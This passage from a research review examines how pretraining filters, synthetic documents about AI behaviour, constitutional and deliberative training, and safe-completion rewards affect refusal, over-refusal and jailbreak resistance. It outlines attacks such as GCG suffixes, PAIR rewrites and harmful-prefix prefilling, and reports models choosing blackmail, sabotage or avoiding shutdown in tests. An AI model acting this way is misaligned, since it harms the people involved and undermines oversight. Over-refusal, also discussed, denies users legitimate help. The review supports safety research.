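The evidence on compliance with harmful requests is weaker than the evidence on toxicity. The researchers attacked the models with GCG, which automatically searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against the model trained on clean data and 82% against the model trained on 10% toxic data. When the researchers also adjusted the models' activations to suppress toxicity, these rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The test used only 200 prompts, so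 this 7.5-point gap could be due to chance.

Filtering a subject out of pretraining data can have the opposite effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, either by dropping whole documents or by replacing only the medical tokens with a placeholder. They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

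The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The method of filtering pretraining data can therefore affect over-refusal even if the later refusal training is identical.

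Rathi and Radford attribute the difference from the toxicity results to what the model has to recognize. Toxic writing mostly uses ordinary words, so a model needs examples to identify it. A model without medical training can recognize medical questions by their unfamiliar vocabulary. But unfamiliarity does not distinguish one medical subject from another, and the filtered models' activations separated neurology from infectious disease less well than the unfiltered model's. Such a model might learn to refuse everything in a filtered field but struggle to refuse only the dangerous part.

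Filtering pretraining data can also limit harm without any refusal, because the model doesn't learn the harmful information. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. According to Rathi and Radford, the resulting models were ten times more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning than models with leading post-training safeguards. Filtering works better against requests that depend on narrow technical knowledge than against requests for harassment or fraud, which need little specialist information.

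### When to start

Maini and colleagues used their interventions from the beginning of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same interventions but varied when they began. They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on safe text until the interventions began. In the 100% condition, the interventions never began, so the model trained on safe text throughout.

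| Start of interventions | Tokens of safe-only text first | Tokens after the start | Average capability score | TriviaQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Earlier starts did not reduce general capability, and they improved factual recall, probably because the rewritten passages contain facts that the safe-only text lacks.

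All four models then received the same instruction tuning, which included refusals from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The team tested the base models, then tested them again after instruction tuning and after further fine-tuning on grade-school math. The team also trained versions with and without the harmfulness tags.

Under ordinary decoding, where the model randomly picks each token from the most likely candidates, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest and the safe-only model was the least safe. Starting at 20% or 60% also worked best after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after the math training, when a 20% start gave the lowest attack success rate.

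Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language and facts before safety training can build on them. Safety text at the very beginning of pretraining might interfere with that learning and teach only shallow rules. They did not test this explanation.

### Why SafeBeam favors an early start

Ordinary beam search writes several candidate responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. SafeBeam also calculates the probability that each candidate's next token would be the harmfulness tag. It discards the half of the candidates for which the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

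Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 30%, 12%, 2% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent. But it always drops half, so if all four candidates were harmful, it would still keep two. It works well only if at least one candidate is safe and the model's tag probabilities correctly identify it.

With SafeBeam, starting the interventions at 0% gave the lowest attack success at all three stages of testing. An early start gives the model more practice at predicting the tag, which should make its tag probabilities more reliable. The models' activations support this explanation. A linear classifier trained on each model's last-layer activations separated safe from unsafe web text best when the model had trained with tags from the start. Without tags, an earlier start improved the separation only slightly.

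The results differed when the team attacked the models with adversarial suffixes generated by GCG. SafeBeam was much more robust in the models that started at 20% or 60% than in those that started at 0% or never. Under ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to GCG's success, so clearly separated activations did not guarantee resistance to an optimized attack.

The team measured over-refusal on ordinary requests from Alpaca. With ordinary decoding, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more refusals, though more of the remaining answers were helpful. These refusals include responses that stopped because the model produced the harmfulness tag. Alpaca has few prompts that resemble harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence of how timing affects responses to borderline prompts.

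### Timing or amount

An earlier start also means more safety text. The model that started at 0% trained on the modified data for 2.5 times as many tokens as the one that started at 60%, so its advantage with SafeBeam could come entirely from the extra tagged passages rather than the timing.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that, in their main results, more safety text did not consistently make models safer. This rules out the possibility that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. When Li and colleagues varied only the amount of toxic text, toxicity after DPO was lowest at an intermediate amount, 15%. If safety text behaves similarly, starts at 20% and 60% could look best even if timing had no effect.

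A better experiment would give every model the same 100 billion tokens of safety text at different points in pretraining, and would repeat each pretraining run. The error ranges for attack success come from sampling responses five times, so they do not cover differences between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues found that the individual pretraining run affects how often attacks succeed, so small differences between starting points are uncertain.

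Neither study tests whether early safety training can replace later safety training, because every model's instruction tuning included refusals. The base-model results show that pretraining alone can reduce harmful text, but continuing a passage is different from answering a user. Testing replacement would require removing the refusals from instruction tuning and comparing the resulting chat models. Developers still rely on later safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered sexual content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining text, but trained a separate safety model afterwards.

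### Text about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text also affects what a model predicts an AI assistant will do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a tempting but harmful option. The AI behaves well in one set of these documents and badly in the other.

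The team tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. These tests measure whether an AI deceives people or seeks power, not whether it refuses a user's harmful request. The table shows how often the base models picked the harmful action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | New scenarios |
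|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. After both models went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples still picked the harmful action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time, compared with 34%). However, the safety data in that later training dealt mainly with toxicity and misuse, and training on scenarios like those in the test might have narrowed the gap.

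The good examples did not have to come early in training. A model that received them only in the last 1% of base training picked the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that received about ten times as many throughout base training. Average capability scores fell by 2 to 4 points in the models trained on good examples.

Developers can therefore add such text in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and other reasoning tasks, without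 safety training.

The copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice scenarios, but by less than Tice and colleagues found. In most tests of chat behavior, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests of agents, the three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI misbehavior a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

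Anthropic had more success training on documents about its constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave, and on stories about AI acting well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this text cut the rate at which a model chose blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, a smaller Claude model kept the benefits of the constitutional documents throughout reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

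The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not show why the benefits lasted in one case but not the other. One plausible reason is that Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training directly. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where the charter and lowest cost led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored the lowest cost reduced this to 13%, but the model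 still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

This is a much harder test than the math fine-tuning that Maini and colleagues used, because math problems do not contradict refusal. Pretraining on refusals may therefore protect a model from unrelated training but not from training on a few examples of complying with harmful requests. Neither experiment tests this possibility directly.

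Baines and colleagues also tested how well models follow rules that fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without giving worked examples. Most conditions used a single training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

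## Teaching refusal through written principles

Developers can train a model with written principles by using them to rewrite its answers or to judge which of two answers is better. They can also teach the model the text itself, so that it can reason from the principles before answering. Developers hope that a model that learns why some requests are harmful will refuse harmful requests that its training examples did not cover. This is hard to test because most of these methods change the training responses, the reasoning and the reward at the same time.

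### Constitutional AI step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant without human labels for harmlessness. Human labelers had rewarded evasive answers when the team trained its earlier assistant, so the new method replaced their harmlessness labels with a constitution of short principles, 16 for rewriting answers and 16 for comparing them.

The first stage is supervised:

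1. A helpful-only model, which human feedback has taught to help but not to refuse, answers a prompt written to provoke harm.
2. The same model criticizes its answer according to a principle picked at random.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, with a new principle each time.
4. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary prompts.

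In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app for it. The criticism is that this would invade the neighbor's privacy. The rewritten answer advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning:

5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
6. A feedback model reads both answers with a randomly chosen principle and gives the probability that each is the better one.
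7. The team trains one preference model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
8. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model against that preference model.

| Step | Source of helpfulness | Source of harmlessness | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting answers | Human comparisons | None | Helpfulness alone |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Helpful-only model's answers | Rewritten answers | Joint |
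| Labeling comparisons | People | Feedback model and principles | Separate |
| Preference model | Human labels | AI labels | Joint |
| Reinforcement learning | Preference model | Preference model | Joint |

Step 4 starts again from a pretrained model, so this is not staged training, even though a helpful-only model comes first. The helpful-only model contributes text but no weights, so safety training has no earlier helpfulness training to overwrite. The method separates helpfulness and safety only in the data and labels.

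### What the 2022 comparisons found

Crowdworkers compared the models' responses about 10,000 times for helpfulness and 8,000 times for harmlessness. After the supervised stage, the constitutional model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human labels for both objectives. It was also less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning, it was the least harmful of all, with little loss of helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive answers.

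However, the comparison gave the constitutional model an advantage. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels had learned from older comparisons, which were collected without that instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Human labels collected under the new instruction might have produced a similar improvement.

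A less evasive model can still over-refuse, for example by explaining at length why it will not answer a harmless question. The team did not test a set of borderline prompts.

With too much reinforcement learning, the model became harsh toward users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and training on these labels made the assistant's responses more extreme. The team got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

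Two smaller tests suggest that the details of the principles mattered little at the rewriting stage. Using more principles did not noticeably change how harmless the rewritten answers were, although the team expected it to make the answers more varied. Asking for a rewrite without a criticism first worked slightly worse in small models and about as well in large ones. Neither test shows how well the finished assistant would have handled new kinds of harm with different principles or none.

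### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI trains the assistant on answers and rewards that the principles helped to produce, but not on the principles themselves, so the assistant has to learn the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that includes the rules in the training text.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model for helpfulness, with no safety data. It then gives the model a harmful or borderline prompt along with the section of its safety policy for that type of request. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer, and a judge model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning,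 using a reward model with access to the policy to score its answers.

In one example, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method that the police cannot trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, OpenAI's o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to evade the police and reviews the policy. It then refuses.

Unlike Constitutional AI, OpenAI's method for o1 trains a single model in stages, starting with helpfulness. OpenAI reports that o1 balanced resisting StrongREJECT jailbreaks and answering XSTest's harmless prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Those models also differed from o1 in pretraining, reasoning ability and safety data, so the result can't be attributed to the written policy. A fairer baseline would be the same reasoning model trained on the same prompts, but with reasoning that never mentions a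 policy.

The base model may also limit what the method can achieve. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to their base models.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI's o3, which also learned through deliberative alignment, still had to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this choice can depend on how a request is worded. One prompt asks for the battery, current and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. The request is dual-use because it could come from someone preparing a fireworks display or someone planning harm. o3 answered it in full, but refused a second prompt that sought the same information and began by asking how to light the charge at a distance. Refusing gives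 little protection if the user can get the answer by rewording the request.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead. The supervised stage follows deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

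r = h × s,

where h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy gets s = 0, a borderline one gets a value in between, and a compliant response gets s = 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation.

The next table applies this rule to the pyrotechnics request, using invented scores. For comparison, a simplified refusal reward gives 1 point for correctly complying or refusing.

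| Response | Refusal reward if the request is judged harmless | Refusal reward if it is judged harmful | h | s | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| No specifications, but safety standards and other safe help | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The refusal reward reverses when the judgment of the user's intent changes, and it gives no extra credit for the useful refusal. Under the product rule, the third response scores highest however the intent is judged. GPT-5's published answer is of this type. It withholds the specifications, refers to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offers to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

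Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also discourages over-refusal more than adding them would. Adding the scores gives a bare refusal 1.1 out of 2, while multiplying them gives it only 0.1 out of 1. On a plainly harmless request, where every response is safe, the multiplied reward equals the helpfulness score.

But the product does not enforce a strict safety limit. A response with a mild violation, at s = 0.8 and h = 0.9, would earn 0.72 and beat the safe response at 0.60. The rule is only as strict as the safety model's scores for borderline violations. Safety scores that are too low can still teach over-refusal. If the safety model gave a good answer about killing a Python process a score of 0.1, a polite refusal with h = 0.3 would earn more.

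OpenAI changed the policy along with the reward. The old policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. The new one restricts responses that would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable procedure. If the user's harmful intent is clear, as when someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should still refuse to give even general information.

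### How well safe-completion worked

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They kept the architecture, pretraining, amount of safety training and other post-training data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

A reasoning model graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Among responses graded safe, helpfulness, scored on a 4-point scale, rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point for malicious ones.

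The grading scale explains much of that last gain. A bare refusal scores 1, and a response that adds safety information without directly helping scores 2, so a model could gain a point by refusing more informatively. That may benefit some users, but it doesn't mean the model answers more harmless requests.

Reviewers also compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts, all about illicit behavior, though some were harmless. Three to five people judged each pair of responses, mostly by their own idea of safety rather than OpenAI's rules. The last two columns exclude ties because a response counts as more helpful only if the reviewer preferred it outright.

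| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completion training | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. The remaining failures tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, safety on malicious requests fell slightly in the controlled pair.

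This is strong evidence that rewarding safe help works better than rewarding refusal, at least for OpenAI's prompts and policies. It provides little evidence on whether written principles work better than examples, because both of the methods compared build on policies the model learns to reason about. The team also did not report results on a separate borderline benchmark such as OR-Bench.

### Answering first and checking afterwards

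A disguised request can be harder to recognize as harmful than the answer it would produce. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model summarizes the answer it would give, checks the summary against a safety policy, and then writes a final response. The user sees only the final response.

The team took summaries of harmful answers from an uncensored model to build the training examples. Another model wrote the safety checks using the relevant policy. The resulting 80,426 examples combine harmful and harmless examples in one mixture, and 56% are harmless. More than half of the harmless examples imitate the style of a jailbreak. For self-harm, the team also included supportive responses so that the model would do more than refuse.

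Cao and colleagues report that their models beat 13 other defenses while keeping over-refusal low, and that training on only 500 examples worked about as well as training on the full set. So few examples could be enough if the model already recognizes most harmful content and mainly needs to learn the procedure. Guo and colleagues restored refusal in fine-tuned models with even fewer examples, between 10 and 50.

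The 500 examples are still varied, because the team drew them at random from the full set. That set includes prompts from three automated attacks, and a random sample of 500 would contain about 46 from PAIR, 55 from PAP and 5 from GPTFuzzer. Good results against those attacks show that the model needs few examples of each, but not that it can resist an unfamiliar one. Testing that requires attacks that supplied no training prompts, such as DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories.

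A reinforcement learning version gives separate rewards for several parts of the output:

- On harmful prompts, the model earns rewards for a safe summary, a safe final response and the correct format.
- On borderline prompts, it earns the same rewards plus one for not refusing.
- On ordinary prompts, it earns rewards for not refusing and for skipping the check.

This version improved robustness but partly undermines the original idea. If the model learns to write a safe summary of its intended answer, the check no longer has a harmful draft to catch, so the model must recognize the danger in the request itself, as it would with ordinary refusal training.

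### Rules, cases and plain refusals

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, come closer to isolating the effect of the written rules. They used supervised fine-tuning on 500 harmful requests to train each model to respond in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, by reasoning from a detailed safety policy (as in deliberative alignment), or by reasoning from a short, general rule with example cases.

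They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite a request until the target model complies, and the version of PAP they used misrepresents the request's purpose. The table shows attack success on StrongREJECT.

| Training response | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
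| Fixed refusal | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Fixed refusals gave the lowest attack success in three of the four columns. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) describes a large body of work in which refusal training generalized poorly to new jailbreaks, but here it generalized better than reasoning did, probably because it made the models indiscriminately cautious. Jin and colleagues found that fixed refusals greatly reduced helpfulness on XSTest's harmless prompts, while reasoning from cases reduced it only a little. With cases, the share of those prompts that Llama answered fell from 88.0% to 85.2%.

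Reasoning from cases beat reasoning from detailed rules in every column, by 1 to 9 points, and was also more helpful. The two sets of examples used the same requests, but GPT-4o had filtered weak examples out of the rule-based set, while the case-based set still contained some bare refusals. Bare refusals lower attack success, so they may explain part of the advantage.

The training algorithm mattered too. Jin and colleagues' method, CADA, keeps the short rule and cases but uses reinforcement learning. The model gets −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with reasoning. On Llama, attack success under PAIR fell from 30.5% to 20.4%, a larger drop than the 7.5 points from replacing detailed rules with cases. The model also answered 89.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts, slightly more than before training.

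That last result is surprising, because every training prompt was harmful and nothing rewarded the model for answering. A KL penalty and a single pass through 500 requests may have kept the model close to its starting point. XSTest may also have missed a small rise in over-refusal.

Giving a model written rules without training it on them does not always help. When Jin and colleagues put the detailed policy in the prompt and told the models to reason from it, the success rate of PAIR jailbreak attacks fell from 84.0% to 55.8% for Deepthought but rose from 44.4% to 78.3% for Llama-3-8B. All the models became less helpful on harmless prompts.

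Nguyen and colleagues, using Gemma-2-9B, found a much clearer benefit from reasoning than Jin and colleagues did. Their training prompts were mostly harmless, while Jin and colleagues trained only on harmful ones. Reasoning may help a model learn which prompts to refuse mainly when the training examples include both kinds, although the two studies also used different models and different reasoning.

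### Training on reasons or on good behavior

In addition to using its constitution for criticism and labels, Anthropic now bases midtraining documents on it and uses individual sections to write and revise example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the explanations in such examples matter or whether showing good behavior is enough.

In fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well in similar generated situations reduced the rate only to 15%.

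For a second dataset, they generated the responses with an added prompt instruction that encouraged the model to think about its role, be open about its reasoning and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts with good behavior. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more fully, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain it.

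This is the most direct comparison of reasons with examples, because the situations were of the same kind and the model made an acceptable choice in both datasets. But besides changing the reasons, the instruction may have made the responses longer, more open with the people involved or more careful in what they did. Asking a model to add equally long but irrelevant explanations would help separate these possibilities.

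A third dataset tested transfer to a less familiar situation, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice without acting itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. Both brought the rate to around 1%, but the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of alignment.

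In the last step of making that dataset, Claude rewrote each response while referring to the relevant section of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The unrevised responses had already come from a prompt that encouraged Claude to follow the constitution, so a general instruction to follow it was not enough. Careful revision helped, but it could have done so by correcting bad advice as well as by adding better reasons.

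More varied training environments also helped. Most of Anthropic's harmlessness training had taken place in simple chats. Adding tool descriptions and more complex system prompts sped up improvement on the test situations, even though the model never needed the tools. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behavior outside the training domains, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Training in varied situations may therefore produce some of the generalization that developers hope to get from principles.

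Kutasov and colleagues measured whether a model would cause harm on its own initiative, not whether it would refuse a user's harmful request. Better reasons might also make refusals more precise, but the experiments included no borderline prompts.

### When stated principles do not transfer

Training text that gives reasons does not always have lasting effects. The synthetic documents in OpenAI's midtraining experiment also explained why an AI rejected the alternative action, but their effects mostly faded. Those documents explained choices in fictional scenarios, whereas Anthropic's described the character of the model being trained, which might make the lessons in Anthropic's documents easier to apply.

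Baines and colleagues found a more serious failure with an invented programming language, "Python 4", whose unusual rules include ending every line with two semicolons. Midtraining documents covered eight such rules, and fine-tuning then demonstrated four of them. During fine-tuning, models of every size got better at those four but used the other four less. If refusal behaves similarly, a developer who teaches a broad policy and then demonstrates refusals for only some kinds of harm could make the model less likely to refuse the other kinds. However, coding conventions are very different from moral rules, and no one has shown this effect for refusal.

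In the same team's trading simulation, the training method affected whether a model followed the charter it had read about. The team fine-tuned a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model only on decisions where the charter and the price agreed. When fine-tuning used supervised examples, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% compared with a control. When it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%.

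When the model did reason, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A model can recall a principle without acting on it. This matters for methods that reward visible reasoning, such as CADA, which gives full reward to any refusal with reasoning without checking whether the reasoning is sound.

The charter is a set of procedures, such as giving the next run to the crew with the fewest runs that year. It tests whether a model extends stated rules and, less directly, whether it understands the reasons for them. A direct test for refusal would train three copies of one model on the same harmful and borderline requests, with the same decision to help or decline for each request. The first copy would see only the decision. The second would also see an explanation specific to the request, and the third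 would see the decision with an equally long explanation based on a general principle. The experimenter would leave whole categories of harm out of training, then measure attack success and over-refusal on them.

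## What each kind of training changes inside the model

Training three copies of a model on different explanations would show how often each one refuses, but not why. A model may refuse because its internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests, or because it has learned to refuse requests containing words such as "kill", and the refusal can read the same in both cases. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that refusal rates also don't show whether a model no longer recognizes harm or recognizes it but fails to act on it. The first problem requires more or better safety data, while the second requires repairing the link between recognition and response.

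Models that behave alike can also react differently to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two copies of a Pythia model received another 500 million tokens of pretraining, one on web text and the other on safety text. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the safety-text copy refused slightly fewer harmful prompts (79.6%, compared with 84.3%). But when both copies then went through the same DPO training, the safety-text copy lost less of its refusal behavior.

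The theorem on training order does not show what each kind of training changes inside the model either. It covers only response probabilities, and two networks can produce the same probabilities through different internal computations.

### Probes and directions

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If the total passes a threshold, the probe predicts, for example, that a request is harmful. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples.

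Researchers can also get a direction by subtracting the average activations on one set of requests from the average on another. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and their averages were (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference, (4, 0), is the harm direction, and the further a new request's activations lie along it, the stronger the harm signal. Cosine similarity compares two directions, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

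An accurate probe may still have learned something other than the property it was meant to detect. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests scored above 98% on data similar to their training data but lost 15 to 99 points on new datasets, probably because they had learned surface patterns. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a model's activations along a direction and checking whether its behavior changes as predicted.

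### Safety in the first few words

Refusals tend to start the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made base models start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could greatly reduce harmful replies by changing only how replies begin.

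Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between chat models and their base models at each token in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to more than 50%. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

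Ordinary training tends to teach the opening words of a refusal more strongly than the rest. If a base model gives the opening "I cannot" a probability of 1%, and the rest of a written refusal 50% after that opening, the loss is 4.6 for the opening and 0.7 for the rest. The two opening words then account for 87% of the total. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that later refusal tokens teach the model little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this imbalance to stronger gradients at early tokens in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

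The training data and the KL penalty both tend to concentrate the effects of refusal training in the first few tokens of a response. People rarely write examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the KL penalty favors changing only a few tokens. These causes should apply whether a developer trains helpfulness and refusal together or separately.

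But training can change more than the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the response starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal, which made models more robust to several attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured how much DPO lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. The average drop was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with their staged curriculum. A drop of 3.3 makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, so standard DPO also changed later tokens in those models.

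*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but reports a different pattern in its own model, which was trained to assess safety before replying. The changes from training were spread across that model's written assessment and peaked near the decision, so shallow alignment is common but avoidable.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the markers after the request. At the end of the request, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the end of the input, they clustered mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

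To test cause and effect, the team asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Shifting a harmless request's activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same shift could make the model refuse the request when it appeared without the question.

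Over-refusal can therefore occur without a mistaken judgment of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests the model refused tended to resemble other harmless requests at the end of the request. Measuring both signals can help identify the cause of an error:

| Error | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils a harmful request | Strong | Weak | Recognition does not lead to refusal |
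| Fulfils a harmful request | Weak | Weak | The model does not recognize the harm |
| Refuses a harmless request | Weak | Strong | Something other than harm triggers refusal |
| Refuses a harmless request | Strong | Strong | The model mistakes the request for a harmful one |

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation between harm and refusal directions in five model families, though only in some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal, while requests disguised as code weakened both. PAIR's rewritten requests do not fit the table, because they weakened the harm signal and the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active.

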